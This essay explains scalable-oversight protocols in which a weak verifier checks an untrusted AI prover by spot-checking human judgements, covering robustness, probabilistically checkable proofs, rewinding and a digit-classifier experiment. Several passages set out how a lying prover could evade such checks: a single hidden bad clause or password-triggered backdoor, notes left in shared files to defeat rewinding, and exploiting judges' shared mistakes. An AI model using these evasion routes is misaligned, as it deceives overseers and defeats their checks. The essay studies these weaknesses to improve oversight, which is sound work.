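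Claims that something is absent usually have this form. A single exception would refute "the company left no unfavourable trial out of its report" or "nobody altered the patient records". One false step can also ruin a mathematical proof. A single study usually can't overturn "most studies find that the drug works", unless the studies are almost evenly divided.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating these two kinds of claim differently. Debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Formal proof may work for some claims about software, such as the claim that a sorting program always returns a sorted list. Proving that a program has no backdoor is harder, because someone first has to define precisely what counts as a backdoor.

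The paper also suggests supporting code with many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Tests are good evidence that a program works on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can write a backdoor that opens only for a particular 128-bit password. A billion tests with random passwords would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it. The tests robustly support the claim that the program almost always behaves well, but the judge wanted to know whether it always does.

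Developers can sometimes make the fragile part smaller instead. If the operating system lets a program send data out only through one 200-line module, the claim that the program doesn't leak passwords depends on just that module and the operating system. The argument is still fragile, since one bad line would ruin it, but a person can read all 200 lines.

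## A long contract checked by sampling a few passages

The debates between Alice and Bob work only if Bob is about as able as Alice and wants to beat her. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked whether a judge could do without Bob. In their contract example, a language model has written a long contract, and someone has to certify that every passage is right. The model, called the prover, may falsely claim that they all are. The verifier, a person with a computer, can question the prover and read passages, but reading is slow. If the contract has 10,000 passages and each takes two minutes to judge, reading all of them takes 333 hours, while reading 300 takes ten hours.

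### When every answer matters

Theorists have known since the early 1990s how a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier that it has done a huge calculation correctly. Their methods need a complete mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for how a lawyer decides whether clause 17 is fair. Chen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, but they report that Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every calculation that consults an oracle.

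The reason is easiest to see when the oracle's answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and the result depends on all of them. Suppose the contract is acceptable only if every passage is, and the verifier has read 9,999 of the 10,000 passages and found them all good, which is no evidence about the last one. The prover can say that the last passage is good, but a lying prover would say the same, so the verifier has to read it too. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), cryptography doesn't help, because efficient checking remains impossible even if the verifier only needs protection from provers with limited computing power.

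### Three hundred spot checks

Chen and colleagues get around this by considering only robust calculations. A calculation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If the prover claims a false result, and that result really follows from the answers it has recorded, then more than a fraction ε of those answers must be false. The probability that q random checks miss all of them is at most

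(1 − ε)^q.

With ε = 1%, the probability that 300 checks all miss the false answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier finds a false answer about 95% of the time. At the same ε, 300 checks would also be enough for a contract of a million passages. But if ten false answers among 10,000 are enough to change the result, 300 checks find one only 26% of the time, and if a single false answer is enough, only 3% of the time.

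The contract, as Chen and colleagues describe it, belongs to the last group. They want every passage to be right, so one bad passage changes the verdict, and their theorem doesn't cover this example. The verifier could check an easier condition, such as whether at least 95% of the passages are right. If 99% are right, a prover would have to misreport about 4% of the answers to change the result, and sampling works well. But a contract with one ruinous clause among 10,000 would meet that condition, and the buyer who signed it would still be bound by that clause.

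A developer who is training the model may be able to accept a 3% chance of detection per contract. If the model puts one bad passage in each of 100 contracts, 300 checks per contract have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and the developer can make the penalty large. This discourages repeated cheating but does little to deter a model that cheats only once, in an important contract.

Robustness is also harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a judge first decides what the contract means by "delivery", and 4,000 later questions rely on that definition. A prover who lies about the definition can then answer all 4,000 questions truthfully, because judges given the false definition would answer the same way. Chen and colleagues count this as one false answer. The calculation is robust only if its result stays the same despite the lie and all the answers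 that follow from it.

### Writing the work so that one error shows everywhere

If the verdict were a simple count, the verifier could sample some passages and ignore the prover. The prover is useful when the verdict comes from a calculation on the answers that is too long for the verifier to repeat. The verifier then has to check the calculation too, and calculations usually aren't robust to errors. For example, computing the parity of a million bits takes 999,999 XOR operations. One wrong operation reverses the result, and a verifier who samples 300 operations has a 0.03% chance of finding it.

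The remedy is to make the prover write its work in an error-correcting code, which turns a text into a longer one so that any two different texts end up differing in many places. Shamir's polynomials can do this. Number the operations from 1 to 999,999, and let A, B and C be polynomials whose values at i are the two inputs and the output of operation i. For bits a and b, XOR is the same as a + b − 2ab, so the expression

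E(x) = C(x) − A(x) − B(x) + 2A(x)B(x)

is zero at every operation that the prover has done correctly. It is zero at all of them exactly when E(x) = Q(x)Z(x) for some polynomial Q, where Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 999,999).

The prover writes down the values of A, B, C and Q at, say, 200 million points, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The verifier picks one of these points at random, reads the four values there and checks that the two sides agree. If any operation is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials whatever Q the prover chose. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than two million points, so a single check has more than a 99% chance of exposing the error, and the chance that ten checks all miss it is less than 1 in 10²⁰. Further checks, also at a few random places, establish that the written values come from polynomials of the right size and that each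 operation takes its inputs from the correct earlier operations.

Theorists call such a text a probabilistically checkable proof. It lets a judge of pieces check the whole by reading a few small pieces, but the check depended on having a formula for XOR, and there is no formula for whether a person would accept a clause. If the prover records a yes for clause 17 where a person would say no, it can encode the false answer just as it would the true one. All the equations will hold, because the calculation on the recorded answers is correct. The only way to detect the false answer is to ask a person about clause 17.

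Chen and colleagues show that checking would be much easier if the oracle itself were a polynomial of fairly low degree. The verifier could then ask it a single question at a random point, and a wrong answer anywhere in the prover's record would almost certainly show up there. The random point usually falls outside the list of real questions. If the oracle is a database, someone with all the entries can compute suitable values for these extra points, but a person has no answer to a question that falls between clause 17 and clause 18.

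The protocols for robust calculations combine the two methods. The prover encodes its recorded answers together with the whole calculation, and the verifier uses the encoding to check that the verdict follows from the answers. The verifier then recovers a few of those answers at random and asks a person the same questions. In the version by Guan and colleagues, a lying prover has at most a 1/12 chance of getting a bad encoding accepted, a 1/12 chance of misleading the verifier about which answers it recorded, and a 1/6 chance that the sample misses its false answers. These add up to 1/3, which ten independent runs reduce to about one in 59,000.

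### Rewinding the prover

The prover must settle on its record before it learns what the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give false answers when the verifier checks the calculation and true ones when the verifier samples passages. Sending the whole record in advance would prevent this, but the record may be enormous. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover instead sends a short fingerprint of the record, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The prover can later reveal any single entry along with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. This is secure only if the prover can't break the hash function.

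Guan and colleagues have the verifier reset the prover between questions, which is rarely possible with an untrusted party. The prover is an AI model, so whoever controls the computer it runs on can save its state and restore it later. The verifier saves the state as soon as the prover has finished its record, asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 905. The prover doesn't remember the first question when it answers the second, so each answer can depend only on the question asked and the saved state, which is as good as having the complete record in writing.

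This needs no cryptography and holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover also does less work, because it doesn't have to compute a fingerprint or even write out the whole encoding. In a test on an ordinary calculation with no oracle, the prover ran about twice as fast as in an advanced existing system, partly because security settings can be lower when the prover gets only one attempt.

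Rewinding fails if the prover can keep notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A model with access to a shared file could write down that it had just answered entry 17 from its false record, then read the note after the rewind and choose an answer to match. An AI agent that can browse the web or send messages could leave such a note in many places, so the verifier would have to cut it off from all of them or restore them too. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, though for a large model each restore means copying its state, and the verifier does one before every query.

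### Sixty-seven million glimpses of a digit

For a test, Guan and colleagues needed an oracle that took little compute to query and was often wrong. They based it on the classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment by Irving and colleagues. That classifier received only a few nonzero pixels of each handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection.

When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, the classifier's score rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Both results depended on requiring the liar to name its digit at the start. When Irving and colleagues dropped this rule and let the liar win if the classifier chose any wrong digit, the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

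In the new experiment, which involves no debate, Guan and colleagues fix an image and a set of random six-pixel views of it, and test whether the classifier classifies more than half of the views as a given digit. They varied the number of views from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. At the largest size, checking every view would take 840,000 times as many consultations.

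The number of checks stays at 76 because a prover would have to falsify a large share of the answers to change the result, about 31% in the median case. The chance that 76 random checks would all miss the false answers is then 0.69⁷⁶, which is less than one in a trillion. If falsifying 1% of the answers were enough (ε = 1%), the same confidence would take about 2,800 checks.

The saving in time is smaller. The verifier is faster than evaluating every view directly only when there are more than about seven million views. At the largest size, it takes an eighth as long, while the prover takes about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. This comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because the classifier's answers were already stored in a table. If each answer took a person two minutes, the number of consultations would matter far more than anything else.

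Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. They chose 50 images on which the first 256 views gave the correct digit by a comfortable margin. The result is also only the majority answer, so the verifier could have sampled about 76 views without a prover and learned nearly as much. A prover is worth using when the calculation combines the answers in a more complicated way or uses them to choose later questions, and these calculations did neither. The experiment shows that the method can be run, but it provides no evidence that real supervision tasks are robust.

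### Asking nine people

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few changed answers can overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to make this precise and which real tasks it would cover.

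Asking more people to judge each passage of the contract makes a lying prover harder to catch. Suppose nine people judge each of the 10,000 passages and all nine object to the one bad passage. To get that passage through, the prover has to falsify five of the 90,000 answers, or one in 18,000, compared with one in 10,000 when there is a single judge. The chance that 300 random checks find a false answer falls from 3% to 1.7%. More judges protect the verdict from careless readers, but robustness depends on the *fraction* of answers that must change, and a prover can put all its lies in one passage.

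Another way to add redundancy is to give the judges overlapping pieces, so that one bad passage affects many answers. For any bad passage to affect 1% of the answers, every passage must appear in 1% of the questions, so each question must cover 100 passages on average. The verifier's 300 checks would then involve reading 30,000 passages, three times the length of the contract, and would have a 95% chance of finding a bad passage. Reading the whole contract once, in pieces, would find it for certain.

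An auditor who samples 300 of a supplier's invoices will almost certainly notice if 5% of them contain overcharges, because the evidence is spread across many invoices. A single ruinous clause, like a single backdoor, appears in only one place, so sampling a few passages of a long contract will probably miss it.

### When the judges all make the same mistake

All this assumes that the person doing the spot check answers correctly. Robustness protects the verifier from a prover that misreports what the judges would say, but much less from mistakes by the judges themselves.

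Suppose the judges all misread the same 2% of passages, as copies of one model may. A majority vote is then wrong on 200 of the 10,000 passages. The prover can record the judges' wrong answers for those 200, and spot checks will confirm every one because the checker makes the same mistake. People share errors too. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Asking nine people who hold the same belief won't correct it.

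Rephrasing the question still helps somewhat here, because a mistake the judges share may depend on what they were asked. Nine tired readers might all approve the clause "Nothing in this agreement shall prevent the supplier from declining to return a payment" when asked whether it is standard. More of them would object if asked whether the buyer gets the money back when the goods never arrive. But the second question does more than reword the first. It tells the judge what to look for, and somebody has to think of it. The drug company's judges correctly answer yes to every paraphrase of "Does page 212 agree with its table?"

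An adversary who writes the input can also choose where the mistakes fall. The 2% is an average over ordinary contracts, and an adversary who finds a construction that judges misread can use it in every clause that matters. The experiment with digits provides some evidence of this. When Irving and colleagues showed their classifier random pixels, its errors were scattered over many pairs of digits. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 when a liar chose some of the pixels, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, as was a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest program couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have ink.

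Guan and colleagues drew their views at random. Suppose a liar instead chose them from a picture of a 4. An image with 100 nonzero pixels has about 1.2 billion six-pixel views. If the classifier labels only one in a thousand of them a 9, the liar has more than a million to choose from and can easily pick 256. Overturning that unanimous result would require changing half of the answers, so it is more robust than the typical result in the experiment. About 42 checks would then establish, with less than one chance in a trillion of error, that the classifier labels most of the chosen views a 9. The protocol would have worked perfectly even though the picture shows a 4.

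A high ε is therefore not evidence that a conclusion is true, and the verifier may not know ε. Guan and colleagues could calculate it because they had the classifier's answer to every view, but the protocol is supposed to make collecting all those answers unnecessary. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating fractional block sensitivity from the answers that Alice claims. If the verifier assumes that ε is 1% for a contract in which one clause decides everything, a lying prover will pass 300 checks 97% of the time.

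Chen and colleagues also assume that the verifier knows the right calculation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave tasks that nobody knows how to do for later work. The drug trial was a milder case, in which somebody had written down a calculation, but the wrong one.
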